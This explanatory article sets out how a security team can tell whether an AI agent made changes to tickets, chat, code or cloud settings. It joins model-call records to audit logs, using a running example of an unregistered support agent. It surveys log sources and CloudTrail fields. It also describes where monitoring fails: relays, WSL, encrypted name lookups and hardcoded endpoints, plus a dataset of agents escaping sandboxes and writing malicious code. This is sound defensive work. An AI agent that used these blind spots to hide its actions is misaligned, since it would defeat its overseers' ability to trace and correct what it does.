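# Detecting AI agents that write to business systems by linking model traffic to cloud, ticketing, messaging and code records

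## What has to be connected: model calls, writes and workloads

An AI agent is software that sends requests to a language model in a loop and carries out the actions specified in the model's replies. Companies use agents to answer support tickets, write code and look after cloud accounts. To do this work, agents close tickets, post messages, push commits and alter firewall rules. The system that an agent changes usually logs the change. The request to the model, if it is logged at all, goes in a different log, often under a different name. A security team that wants to know whether an agent made a given change therefore has to join two records that weren't designed to fit together. The question tends to come up after something has gone wrong, for example when a log attributes a change to an employee who says she didn't make it.

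Technical definitions of an agent centre on a loop between a language model and a set of tools. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards, defines an agent as a workload that repeats this loop until either the model or the agent's own logic ends the task. A workload is a running piece of software that an observer can tell apart from others, such as a process, container, function or hosted agent. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), which presents a detector for agents on Windows computers, adds that the software must have its own tools for acting on its surroundings, such as a shell or browser. By this definition, a script of a few dozen lines can be an agent, but a chatbot that only answers questions is not.

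*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, describes agents as systems that can make decisions and act "with limited human supervision". That description is reasonable but hard for an investigator to apply, because a log entry rarely shows how much supervision there was.

### A service nobody registered

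Suppose Ruth, an engineer on a company's support team, writes a small service and deploys it as a function in the company's account at AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, without telling the security team. A customer reports that an invoice will not download. The service reads the ticket and sends its text and a description of the service's tools to a model at an outside provider. The model's reply selects a first action, raising the ticket's priority, and the service edits the ticket and reports the result to the model. Further replies lead the service to post a message in the on-call chat channel, open a pull request (a proposed code change that waits for review) and change the access policy on the storage bucket that holds the invoices, after which it stops.

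A model call is one request to the model and its reply. A write is an action that changes the state of a business system. The example has four writes: the ticket edit, the chat message, the pull request and the bucket policy. Reading the ticket is not a write. If each reply selects one action, the service makes five model calls, including a last one that ends the task. The sequence that Kasselman and colleagues set out also allows one reply to select several actions, and then two calls would cover all four writes. An analyst should therefore not expect the number of model calls to match the number of writes.

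To make a write, the service has to present a credential, meaning a key, token or certificate. According to AWS's *How IAM works*, a person or application presents credentials, and AWS matches them to a principal that the account trusts, then checks whether that principal may perform the action. The principal is the account or role under which the system records the action, not the software itself. Under the definition in AWS's *IAM Identities*, a principal can represent a human user or a program, and several programs can share one.

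Ruth's service needs a separate credential for each system. She used whatever was at hand, so the records look like this:

| Step | Where a record may exist | Identity in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the ticket | The ticketing system's access log, if it keeps one | Ruth, because the service uses her personal token |
| Calls the model | The provider's usage records; the company's network logs | An API key that Ruth created; a network address |
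| Edits the ticket | The ticket's history | Ruth |
| Posts to the channel | The chat platform's message record | A bot account, "support-helper" |
| Opens the pull request | The code host's records | "build-bot", an account that three other programs also use |
| Changes the bucket policy | CloudTrail, the AWS audit log | The role "support-tools" and a session name |

An audit log is a system's own record of who did what and when. Here the records contain five identities for one piece of software, and none of them identifies it as an agent. The ticket history is the most misleading, because anyone reading it would conclude that Ruth edited the ticket by hand. She had given the service her own permissions, which is called delegated access.

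The cloud record is better. According to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, an entry for a request made with temporary credentials gives the role, the session name and the time AWS issued the credentials. If the request came from a function, the entry can also identify the function that received the credentials, which would let an analyst identify Ruth's service. However, the entry may omit the access key's identifier for security reasons.

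Using a mixture of identities for agents seems to be common. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports the industry association's January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals. In it, 52% of organisations gave agents a workload identity, 43% used shared service accounts and 31% let agents work under a human user's identity. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports that, in the same survey, 36% gave the agent a dedicated identity and 12% were unsure. The shares add up to well over 100% because many organisations do several of these at once. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

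The survey's headline result is that 68% cannot clearly tell agent actions from human ones, but Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) words it as "cannot very clearly distinguish". If that wording is closer to the survey question, the 68% would include people who can tell the two apart fairly well.

### Three claims about a call and a write

Suppose an analyst starts from the changed bucket policy and suspects that a model caused the change. She might try to show any of three claims, each stronger than the last.

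She could show that a model call and the write happened close together. She needs two timestamps from clocks that agree, and a matching window, which is the longest delay at which she counts the two as a match. She needs no identities, so the claim is easy to establish but weak. Suppose the company's software makes 120 model calls an hour at random moments, and she allows a delay of one minute. On average, two calls will fall in the minute before any given write, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻², or about 86%. The chance is the same for a write that a person made by hand. In a company that uses models a lot, the fact that a write closely followed a call somewhere in the organisation is almost no evidence that they are linked. Timing becomes useful only once she has narrowed the calls down to a few candidates.

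She could show that the same workload made both the model call and the write. To do that, she has to trace each record to one piece of software. For the bucket policy, the function's identity in CloudTrail may be enough. For the pull request, she can trace the record only to "build-bot", which leaves four candidates. The model call is often harder to trace, because she needs either an API key that only one program uses or a record of which process or function opened the connection. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an antipattern for agents, partly because such keys do not convey identity. Anyone who copies the key can use it, and the provider's records will look the same.

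Even when a model call and a write are firmly linked to one workload, the call may not have caused the write. For example, Ruth's service might also restore the bucket policy from a fixed file at two every morning, and at the same hour send the day's tickets to the model for a summary. Both events would come from one function, seconds apart, but the model's reply would have nothing to do with the policy change.

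The strongest claim is that the model's reply led to the write, meaning that with a different reply the service would have done something else or nothing. Good evidence for this is a stored reply that contains the action, the bucket's name and the new policy, followed by a write with the same contents. A trace identifier, which software passes from one request to the next so that an analyst can join the records, also helps. It shows that two events belong to one task, but not whether the reply determined the write. The service's code can settle the question if it can change the bucket only by acting on the reply. The company may not have this evidence. It may not store replies, which can contain customer data, and it may not have found the service's code.

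The third claim can be true even when the first two are not, because an agent can hand an action to a different workload, such as another agent or an MCP server (a program that offers tools to an agent through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol). If a colleague merges Ruth's pull request the next day and a deployment pipeline then changes a second cloud setting, a model's reply contributed to that change. But the pipeline never called a model, and the delay is far longer than any sensible matching window. An analyst who tries the third test only after the first two pass would miss the model's part in the change.

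Better records would make most of this routine. Kasselman and colleagues would require every audit event to include the following:

- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the person or system that delegated access, if there was one
- the resource, the requested action and the authorisation decision
- a timestamp and an identifier that links the event to its transaction or request

They also ask for the risk assessment behind a decision and for any later withdrawal of access. With those fields on both the model call and the write, the second claim can be checked with a lookup and the third becomes much easier to check. As of September 2026, the status page for the draft by Kasselman and colleagues listed it as adopted by a working group on workload identity and replaced by a successor document, so the text is still changing and is not binding. NIST was at an earlier stage. In February 2026,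 Booth and colleagues were asking companies how agents could log their actions verifiably and how to tie those actions back to a human's authorisation. A standard also helps only with software whose developers follow it, and Ruth wrote her service in an afternoon without looking at one.

### Three places an agent can run

Where the agent runs determines which of the two records the company can collect, and so how much an analyst can find out.

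An agent on an employee's computer usually acts with that employee's privileges, and its writes tend to appear under the employee's name. Security software on the machine can observe the process, what started it and which commands it runs. Network monitoring reveals less. Canale and Soulis point out that it shows an encrypted connection but not the process that opened it, misses laptops outside the corporate network, and shows nothing when the model runs on the laptop itself.

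Ruth's service runs in the second kind of place, the organisation's own servers or cloud account. This is the most favourable case because the company controls the platform, so it can record outgoing connections as well as writes and check which function held which credential. The agent is still hard to pick out. tianpan.co's *Shadow Agents* (2026), a blog post about agents that developers add to existing software, argues that an agent's traffic inside an approved service looks like the service's normal internal traffic. The post gives no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible. If the ticketing integration already calls a model to translate messages, a new loop that also edits cloud settings adds more calls to a destination that the security team has already accepted. The destination can also be uninformative because cloud platforms resell models under the customer's own subdomain,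 as Canale and Soulis note.

The third place is a vendor's platform. GitHub's cloud coding agent, for example, edits files and runs tests in a cloud environment and leaves no trace on the developer's laptop. The model calls travel between the vendor and whichever model it uses, so the customer usually sees only the write. There are exceptions, such as a vendor product that reaches the model through the customer's own cloud account. Otherwise, the customer has no model call to link to the write, so its own records cannot support even the weakest of the three claims.

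The identity recorded on a write may not show who made it. AWS gives an example in which an outside provider uses temporary delegated access to a customer's account. The log entry shows a role called Alice, and a separate field, `invokedByDelegate`, holds the provider's account number. An analyst who overlooks that field would wrongly attribute the request to Alice. The field appears only with this kind of access, so it will be missing if the provider uses an ordinary access key. It also doesn't show whether the request came from an agent, the provider's staff or an ordinary script. Some services set an agent marker, a field indicating that a request came through an agent. Without such a marker or the provider's own logs, an analyst can conclude only that the provider's account made the change, with the role of any model unknown.

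### Why a list of approved tools is not enough

Surveys suggest that a company's list of allowed AI tools would have gaps, so treating everything else as a violation may not be a substitute for this work. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. In the past year, 82% had discovered previously unknown agents, by their own account, and 68% reported high confidence in their visibility into agents. Token Security, which sells a product for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

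The press release claims that 82% of enterprises *have* unknown agents, but the question did not measure that, because an agent a team has already discovered is no longer unknown. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* gives a fuller wording, "at least one AI agent or workflow", so a single forgotten automation would count. The figure supports the conclusion that inventories miss things, but it does not measure how many agents they miss.

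Respondents to the Token Security survey said these agents turned up in internal automation or scripting environments (51%), language-model platforms with custom tools and plugins (47%), business software with built-in automation (40%) and workflows that developers had created (40%). A list of products is a poor way to find agents in most of these places. A script has no installer or product name for a software inventory to match, and an automation feature may be added to a product that was approved years ago.

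A complete list would not answer the analyst's question about the bucket either. If Ruth had registered her service, the policy change would still have appeared under "support-tools", and someone would still have had to connect it to her function and then to a model's reply. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, reports that the security vendor Arkose Labs surveyed 300 enterprise leaders in February 2026 and found only 26% very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident. The survey measured confidence, so the share who could produce the proof may differ.

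## Recording model calls and the process that made them

The analyst investigating the bucket policy has a good record of the write in CloudTrail, but she still needs a record of the model call. Ideally, it would include the time of the call, the process that made it, the user who ran that process, the API key, and the text of the prompt and reply. No common log includes all five for every agent in a company, so she will usually have to combine two or three logs. Her choice depends on which logs the company had turned on before the incident, because nobody can recreate most of them afterwards.

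### What each log contains

The table shows what each kind of log usually holds. Products differ and field names change between versions, so an analyst should write her queries from the operator's current documentation. She can test them by making one model call from a known machine at a known time and looking for it in every log.

| Log | Time | Process | User | Key | Content | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
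| DNS queries | Of the lookup | No | Only through the machine's address | No | No | Repeat calls; local models; laptops using another DNS server |
| Web proxy or firewall | Of the connection, or of each request if the proxy decrypts | No | If users sign in to the proxy | Only if the proxy decrypts | Only if the proxy decrypts | Local models; laptops off the network |
| Cloud flow logs | An interval | No | No | No | No | Host names; functions outside the company's own network |
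| Endpoint telemetry | Of the connection | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | Virtual machines; vendor-hosted agents |
| Model gateway | Of each call | Through the key | If each user has a key | Yes | Optional | Calls that go around the gateway |
| Cloud platform's invocation logs | Of each call | Through the role | Through the role | The principal | Optional | Models bought elsewhere |
| Provider's administrator logs | Often a total per period | No | The account holder | Usually | Depends on the contract | Personal accounts; other providers |
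| Agent's own telemetry | Of each call | Yes | If the developer adds it | Rarely | Often optional | Agents whose developer left it off |

Before connecting to a model provider, a program asks a DNS server for the provider's address. The server's log records the time, the name requested and the address of the machine that made the request. These records are easy to collect and are available even though the later connection is encrypted. But the log doesn't record the calls themselves. The machine stores the answer for a while, so one lookup may precede hundreds of calls, and a program that keeps its connection open doesn't need to look up the name again.

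Firewalls and non-decrypting proxies have a similar problem because they log connections, and one connection can carry many calls. If an agent connects at 10:00, makes forty calls and disconnects at 10:50, the firewall may write a single entry. An analyst then has no call times to match against other records within a one-minute window. Canale and Soulis point out that she also cannot tell an unapproved script from an approved application when both call the same provider.

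A proxy that decrypts traffic records each request, including the API key and the text. It presents its own certificate in place of the provider's, and some programs reject that certificate and fail to connect. It is also the most intrusive of these options.

Cloud flow logs summarise the traffic between two addresses over an interval and contain no host names. They may not cover Ruth's service, because cloud functions often run on the platform's network and a customer's flow logs cover only the customer's own network.

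### Finding the process

On laptops and servers, endpoint telemetry is the usual way to get from a connection to a process. Canale and Soulis give the example of Sysmon, Microsoft's logging tool for Windows. Its event 1 records the creation of a process, event 3 a network connection and event 22, if an administrator has enabled it, a DNS query together with the process that made it. An analyst who starts from a firewall entry can work back as follows:

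1. Take the source address, source port and time from the entry.
2. Find out which machine held that address at that time.
3. On that machine, find the connection event with the same source port, and read off the process.
4. Follow the process-creation events back to the parent process, the user and the command line.

Address translation between the laptop and the firewall breaks the first step unless the company also logs the translations. If DNS events include the process name, the analyst can skip the firewall logs, and the method then works for a laptop on a home network.

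Endpoint telemetry also gives the best chance of finding a local model, which sends nothing over the network. Canale and Soulis's detector looks for processes that listen on a port used by a local model runtime such as Ollama, connect to such a port, or have loaded a known inference library. In all five test runs, it found an agent that was using a stand-in for a local model server. It would probably miss a user who changed the port and used an unfamiliar library. The detector missed an agent inside WSL 2, the Linux environment on Windows, because the agent's processes and connections belonged to a virtual machine that the host's process and connection tables do not cover.

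None of this helps with Ruth's service, because a company usually can't install its endpoint sensor underneath a cloud function. For workloads like this, the better records come from whatever system handles the model call.

A model gateway is a service that a company places between its programs and the model providers. If each program has its own gateway key, the gateway's log links every call to one program and gives the exact time. The provider may then see only the gateway's key, which makes the provider's records less useful. A gateway covers only the programs that use it. According to Canale and Soulis, most agents and their software libraries let a user change the route to a model with one environment variable. The company therefore has to block direct connections to providers if it wants the gateway's log to be close to complete.

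Companies can also buy models through a cloud platform service such as Amazon Bedrock. The platform then records each model call under a principal, as it does for a write. If Ruth's service had called a model this way using the role "support-tools", the call and the bucket change should both have appeared under that role, and the analyst could have compared their session details directly. This is probably the easiest case. The platform may keep the text of prompts and replies in a separate log that an administrator has to turn on.

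Ruth's service calls an outside provider with a key she created. If she created it in the company's account, the provider's administrator pages may show the key's name, owner and usage. Some usage reports give only hourly or daily totals, which would show that the key was active but not whether a call came just before the bucket change. If she used a personal account, the company has no administrator access and would have to ask her.

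The agent's own telemetry can be the fullest record. It may contain each reply, the tool the agent then used, and a trace identifier that links the two. But the software under investigation writes this telemetry, so a bug or an intruder can alter it. Ruth also never turned it on. Some monitors, such as the research tool AgentSight, avoid relying on the agent's telemetry by reading the text on the machine before it is encrypted.

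Sign-on records can help find programs that none of these logs cover. Cloudflare's *Review out-of-band AI use* describes connecting the company's monitoring service to Google Workspace, Microsoft 365 or GitHub to see which outside applications users have signed in to. This method needs no proxy or software on the laptop. It shows that someone linked an account to an AI product, but it doesn't record individual model calls. A service that uses only an API key may never produce a sign-on event.

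A good start for a company with nothing in place would be to collect process, connection and DNS events on laptops, and to require a separate key for each program on its servers and functions. It could enforce the keys at a gateway or on the cloud platform, and block other routes to the models. Together, these measures would identify the process or program behind most model calls. Network logs can't do this, even if the company keeps them for longer.

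### Building the list of model endpoints

DNS, proxy and endpoint records contain destinations, and someone has to decide which destinations are models. The list that Canale and Soulis published for this purpose has 184 entries:

| Category | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Model providers | 50 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral |
| Inference platforms, which host open-weight models | 29 | Groq, Together AI |
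| Web assistants | 28 | ChatGPT, Perplexity |
| Aggregators, which resell many models through one service | 25 | OpenRouter |
| Developer tools | 24 | GitHub Copilot, Cursor |
| Agent infrastructure | 11 | Browserbase, hosted MCP servers |
| Hosted gateways | 8 | Portkey, Cloudflare AI Gateway |
| Relays, which offer a provider's service under another name | 7 | Public resellers |
| Model downloads | 2 | Ollama's model registry |

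Only 50 of the entries are model providers, so a team that listed just the providers it had heard of would miss many routes. The categories also need different handling. A connection to a model registry may mean someone downloaded a model, and calls to that model then stay on the laptop. A connection to a web assistant usually comes from a person's browser, so Canale and Soulis leave browser traffic out of their detector and rely on the web proxy to cover it.

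An entry can be an exact host name, a suffix that matches many names, or a range of addresses. Suffixes are necessary for services such as Azure OpenAI, where each customer has its own subdomain. They work well on a DNS server's log, which contains the full names. On the Windows computer that Canale and Soulis tested, their program couldn't list the local DNS cache and could only look up exact names in it, so it couldn't identify Azure customers' subdomains that way.

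Address ranges give the firmest evidence, but only if the provider uses them for nothing else. Anthropic documents such ranges for its API. Many other providers sit behind a content-delivery network, whose servers handle traffic for many unrelated sites, so an address alone proves little. The analyst then also needs the domain name, which may be available only briefly. The DNS cache in the Canale and Soulis study kept it for a few minutes at most. Eight of the 184 entries, including huggingface.co, also serve ordinary traffic, so a connection to one of them shouldn't count as a model call without more evidence.

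Relays are the hardest to list because anyone can set one up under a harmless name. One way to find them is to look in configuration for a variable such as `OPENAI_BASE_URL` that points to an unlisted host, then check that host. Canale and Soulis found a test agent this way, but in every run their detector missed another agent whose author had written the relay's address into the script.

The list goes out of date quickly. An earlier version of the list above lacked Anthropic's IPv6 range. Canale and Soulis recommend maintaining such a list like an antivirus database, using vendors' documentation, analysts' catalogues and the unknown relays that the company's own machines report. Commercial lists are much longer but have the same weakness. Microsoft's Defender for Cloud Apps catalogues more than 31,000 applications, but according to its documentation, as quoted by Canale and Soulis, it "can't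 discover apps that aren't in the catalog".

The company should therefore keep the raw DNS and connection logs as well as the matches, so that when a new provider goes on the list, the analyst can search earlier traffic for it. She should also record which version of the list she used, because searching the same logs with a later version may find model calls that the first search missed.

### What Encrypted Client Hello hides

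When a program opens an encrypted connection, its first message normally includes the server's name in readable form, so a firewall can log the name without decrypting anything. Encrypted Client Hello, a published internet standard, encrypts the server's name. If a provider is behind a shared delivery network, the firewall may then be able to log only the network's address and a general name that many sites share.

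According to the standard, which Canale and Soulis cite, encrypting the server name is not enough to hide the server from someone who can still see the DNS lookup or the address. A company that runs the DNS server can read the provider's name in the lookup, and the address is enough to identify a provider that has its own address range. A program that uses a company proxy in the ordinary way also sends the proxy the name of the destination host before encryption begins. Endpoint telemetry that records the DNS query still contains the name, and gateway logs don't depend on the connection's first message, where the name is encrypted.

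If an agent on an unmanaged laptop uses an outside DNS service over an encrypted connection and calls a model provider behind a shared content delivery network, the company's firewall records little more than a connection to that network. Fingerprints of the encrypted handshake, such as JA3 and JA4, can indicate which software library opened the connection, but an agent written in Python may use the same library as an ordinary script.

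### What packet sizes and timing reveal

Even without a name, an observer can still measure the size, direction and timing of packets. Models produce text in small pieces called tokens, and many services send these to the user as they appear. Encryption adds a roughly constant amount to each piece without hiding its length:

size of encrypted data = size of original data + constant

The sequence of sizes and pauses therefore carries some information about the reply. Researchers have tested how much in three different settings, with some impressive results, but none of the tests measured what the analyst needs.

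McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tried to recognise conversations about one topic, the legality of money laundering, from the sizes and timings of a model's encrypted replies. They put 100 versions of a question about it to each of 28 models, up to 100 times per version, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. For each model, they trained classifiers on the replies and tested them on wordings held back from training. On 17 models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, with recall, the share of on-topic conversations that are flagged. The scores were lower for Google's Gemini models, at about 82% to 84%, and Amazon's Nova models, at about 71% to 78%.

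The paper also estimates performance when only one conversation in about 10,000 concerns the topic. For 17 models, it projects 100% precision while finding 5% to 20% of the target conversations. The attack may be that precise, but the test sample is too small to establish it for such a rare event. Even if the test had included all 11,716 unrelated questions and none had triggered a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 3,900. At that rate, 10,000 unrelated conversations would produce two or three false alarms, compared with at most 0.2 correct detections.

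McDonald and Bar Or also tested random padding, grouping tokens together and injecting extra packets as defences. Each made the attack less effective, but none stopped it. Some providers have since added countermeasures, so the attack may now be less effective against their services. The attack also depends on the model sending its reply piece by piece. An agent that waits for the whole reply before acting can request it all at once, which would leave much less to measure.

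In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked whether traffic shows which agent someone is using. Their system, AgentPrint, covers 50 popular GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and tools. They wrote 150 prompts for each GPT to exercise its main functions and submitted them with an automated browser, which gave 7,311 usable traffic recordings. They divided each recording into 1,800 equal time windows, counted the packets and bytes sent in each direction in every window, and trained a neural network on the counts.

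AgentPrint identified the right GPT with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.866 when it used all the traffic from the browser session, including files from other sites. With only the traffic to and from ChatGPT, the score was 0.824. In a harder test that included GPTs outside the chosen 50, the scores were 0.848 with all traffic and 0.812 with only ChatGPT traffic.

These are good results for a 50-way choice, but the conditions were favourable. Zhang and colleagues left out GPTs that used no special tools and discarded short text-only conversations. They also assumed that the user talks to one GPT at a time and does nothing else online. More importantly for the analyst, the tools in these GPTs run on OpenAI's servers, so the recordings capture traffic between a person's browser and an agent. She wants to observe traffic between an agent and its model. A company might use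 AgentPrint to detect that an employee is using a particular GPT, but could not use it to recognise Ruth's service, because nobody has recordings of that service to train on.

In *ANT*, the closest study to the analyst's problem, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran agents on cloud servers and recorded both the packets and the agents' session logs. Each task had its own virtual network so that traffic from different tasks didn't mix. The dataset has 3,114 episodes, each one run of an agent on one task. Of the 20 tasks, 17 are ordinary, such as writing code, answering questions and operating applications. The other three are misuse: writing malicious code, escaping a sandbox and attacking a website.

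Li and colleagues tested 13 existing methods of traffic analysis, some of them designed to recognise websites. All 13 exceeded 0.90 accuracy at separating malicious episodes from benign ones, but a program that labelled every episode benign would score 0.904, because the test set had 189 benign episodes and only 20 malicious ones. Seven methods found fewer than half of the malicious episodes. The table compares three of the methods with the program that always answers "benign", using counts calculated from the methods' published rates.

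| Method | Accuracy | Malicious episodes found, of 20 | Benign episodes flagged, of 189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "benign" | 0.904 | 0 | 0 |
| AWF | 0.904 | 3 | 3 |
| FlowLens | 0.923 | 4 | 0 |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 0.976 | 17 | 2 |

AWF is exactly as accurate as a program that never raises an alarm, because its three false alarms offset its three correct detections. Deep Fingerprinting is clearly useful, but it found 17 of only 20 malicious episodes, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 62% to 97%.

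Four of the methods caught nearly every website attack but none of the malicious code-writing or sandbox escapes. Scanning a website produces a distinctive burst of requests, but an agent writing malicious code sends much the same traffic as one writing ordinary code, and the difference is in the encrypted text.

The methods did worse on finer questions. When they had to identify which of five kinds of work an agent was doing, the best reached an accuracy of 0.727. When eight of them had to classify individual steps, such as a search or a page download, into 47 groups, accuracy ranged from 0.355 to 0.462. On the five-way question, accuracy averaged 5.56 percentage points higher when Li and colleagues gave the methods only the model-call traffic instead of all the traffic. A team trying this kind of analysis should therefore separate out the model traffic first, which requires a good endpoint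 list.

ANT barely covers writes. Benign tasks that changed a system's state ran against simulated services on local machines, so the dataset has no traffic from an ordinary agent editing a ticket in a real hosted system or changing a real cloud policy. Li and colleagues acknowledge that timing in their controlled environments may differ from real use. They also split each task's episodes between training and testing, so every method was trained on examples of every task in the test. A company's own agents will do tasks that were not in the training data.

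Packet analysis is a fallback for investigations where the company has a traffic capture and nothing better. Investigators could use it to flag an unidentified connection for attention. But as Canale and Soulis note, it requires a capture point on the path and trained models, and it produces a probability without identifying a process or user. If the company can install a sensor on the machine, it can identify the process directly with less effort.

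### Reading prompts and replies

A stored reply that matches the write is usually the strongest evidence that the model led to it. This is a reason to record content, because a company that records none will sometimes be unable to explain what its software did.

The harm from recording prompts falls largely on people who have nothing to do with the incident. Employees tell chatbots about private matters, and support tickets contain customers' details. A store of every prompt would also attract intruders, since prompts can include source code and passwords.

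According to Canale and Soulis, an employer's legal basis for monitoring under the EU's data protection regulation would normally be its legitimate interest in securing its systems. Consent is a poor basis because an employee can rarely refuse freely. The employer must collect no more than it needs, tell employees about the collection, and should assume that it has to do a formal impact assessment before putting a sensor on every laptop. In France, which they give as a strict example, employers with at least fifty staff must also consult the works council before they introduce monitoring, and the regulator generally considers permanent surveillance excessive. These rules apply to metadata as well as content, but a company that reads every prompt will find it harder to show that it collects only what it needs.

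A sensible compromise is for the company to log the model's replies to Ruth's function at a gateway but not employees' own chats, which may be private. The logs will still contain customers' data from the tickets, so the company should keep the text for a short time, restrict who can open it and record each time someone does. It could also store only the part of each reply that specifies an action, such as the tool and its settings. That is often the part an investigator needs, although the settings may include a message to a customer. Separating software from employees is harder on a laptop, where a coding agent's session mixes an employee's own words with the model's instructions.

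Metadata is less intrusive than content, but it can still expose people. Canale and Soulis point out that an hourly record of active tools shows when each employee works with an agent. Zhang and colleagues tried to infer people's occupations from the agents they use. For 49 real participants, the correct occupational group out of 12 was among the top three guesses 69.1% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The test used participants' stated preferences rather than their traffic, so someone observing traffic would first have to identify the agents and would probably do worse. A company that keeps only metadata should still limit how long it keeps it and who can search it.

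The analyst can often show that a call and a write were close in time and came from the same workload without reading any content, such as a customer's ticket. Suppose the provider's records list five calls from Ruth's key in the minute around the bucket change, and only the function uses that key. Together with the function's identity in CloudTrail, those records are good evidence that the calls and the change came from the same workload.

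Metadata generally can't show that a model's reply determined the write, but it can sometimes provide evidence against a model's involvement. If the records show no model call from the function in the hours before the write, a reply is less likely to have led to it. This inference depends on how complete the logs are, because calls sent through a relay missing from the endpoint list, or made to a model running inside the function, wouldn't be recorded as model calls.

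## Recording writes in cloud accounts

The bucket policy change has the best record of the four writes that Ruth's service made, because CloudTrail logs changes to an AWS account's settings by default. The entry still needs careful reading, because some fields don't mean quite what their names suggest, and the software that makes the request can put any text in one of them.

### One CloudTrail entry, field by field

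These are the main fields of an entry for Ruth's change, with made-up values:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `eventTime` | 2026-09-14T10:42:07Z | When the request finished, in UTC |
| `eventSource`, `eventName` | s3.amazonaws.com, PutBucketPolicy | The service and the action |
| `userIdentity` | Role "support-tools", session "ticket-service" | The principal and its session |
| `creationDate`, inside `userIdentity` | 2026-09-14T08:15:31Z | When the session began |
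| `sourceIPAddress` | 203.0.113.24 | Where the request came from |
| `userAgent` | Boto3/1.40.1 | The client software, here AWS's Python library |
| `requestParameters` | The bucket's name and the new policy | What the caller asked for |
| `readOnly` | false | The action is of a kind that makes changes |
| `errorCode` | Absent | The service reported no error here |

According to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*, the time in each entry comes from the machine that handled the request, and AWS services generally synchronise their clocks, so any clock error should be small compared with a one-minute matching window. AWS's sample entries give times only to the second, so if an agent makes three changes within a second, the timestamps won't show their order. The position of the entries in the file won't show it either, because they appear in no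 particular order, according to AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events*.

CloudTrail also logs requests that fail. A denied attempt to change the policy would have the same action name and `readOnly` value as a successful one, so the analyst has to check `errorCode` before she calls the entry a write. She should check `responseElements` too, since some services put their error messages there.

If the company stored the model's reply, the analyst can compare the policy in that reply with the one in the CloudTrail entry's request parameters. CloudTrail omits the parameters if they exceed 100 KB, but a bucket policy is much smaller than that. The entry doesn't contain the old policy, so to find out what changed, she needs the previous `PutBucketPolicy` entry or a saved copy of the bucket's settings.

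The source address is less informative here than it would be for a laptop, because Ruth's function runs on Amazon's network and the address is probably one of Amazon's. When one AWS service makes a request to another on a customer's behalf, the field contains the service's name instead of an address.

AWS warns in its reference on permission conditions that the caller provides the client string in `userAgent` and can set it to anything. Even an accurate value may not help much, because when a coding agent runs a command with AWS's command-line program, the string usually looks the same as if a person had typed the command.

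If a change involves two AWS accounts, each can receive its own entry. The entries have different event identifiers but the same `sharedEventID`. An analyst can use this shared value to avoid counting the same write twice.

### What the default settings miss

CloudTrail divides most activity into management events and data events. Management events are operations on a resource and its settings, such as creating a bucket or changing its policy. Data events are operations that use the resource, such as reading a file in the bucket or running a function. By default, CloudTrail records management events but not data events.

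The bucket policy change is a management event, which CloudTrail records by default, so the analyst has a record of it. If Ruth's service had deleted an invoice from the bucket, CloudTrail would not have recorded the deletion under its default settings, because deleting an object is a data event.

AWS gives every account a free Event history, which covers the past 90 days of management events in one region. To keep events longer, a company has to set up a trail, which delivers them to a storage bucket, or an event data store, which it can query. A reasonable minimum is a trail that records management events in all regions, plus data events that change or delete something in important buckets and databases. Recording every read as well can be expensive and adds little to an investigation of writes.

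Entries also arrive late. CloudTrail usually delivers them to a trail within about five minutes, but Amazon doesn't guarantee this. A rule that joins model calls to writes should therefore compare event times rather than arrival times, and run again later to pick up late entries. When CloudTrail adds an entry late or corrects one, an `addendum` field can give the reason, such as a delivery delay or a service outage. An analyst who finds nothing ten minutes after an incident should search again later before concluding that nobody changed anything.

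Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure make a similar division:

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of changes to settings, on by default | Management events | Admin Activity logs | Activity log |
| Log of access to data, mostly off by default | Data events | Data Access logs | Resource logs |
| Field for the principal | `userIdentity` | `principalEmail` | `caller` |
| Client string | `userAgent` | `callerSuppliedUserAgent` | Usually none in the Activity log |
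| Standard retention of changes to settings | 90 days | 400 days | 90 days |

Google's name for the client string is the clearest because it shows that the caller supplies the value. Azure's Activity log records writes but not ordinary reads. Its entries can include the ID of the application that a person signed in through, which helps when an agent uses delegated access. On Google Cloud, Azure and AWS, a company that never turned on the data logs can't investigate an agent that edited or deleted stored files.

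### How AWS marks requests from its own MCP servers

None of the fields so far was designed to identify agents. In late 2025, AWS introduced MCP servers that it runs for its customers, and requests that go through them carry two agent markers. The most general of these servers, the AWS MCP Server, has a tool that can run any AWS operation, and AWS puts the number of operations at more than 15,000. If an agent used it to change the bucket policy, the request would go through these steps:

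1. The agent's software signs a request with a principal's credentials and sends it to the MCP server.
2. The server checks the signature and adds the markers to the request's context, which is the information AWS uses to decide whether to allow a request.
3. The server forwards the request to the storage service on the principal's behalf.
4. The storage service checks whether the principal may change the policy. The company's rules can take the markers into account.

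One marker, `aws:ViaAWSMCPService`, is true if the request came through any MCP server that AWS runs. The other, `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP`, contains the server's name, such as `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com`. A company can use these markers to let an engineer delete files directly but stop an agent using the same role from deleting them through the server.

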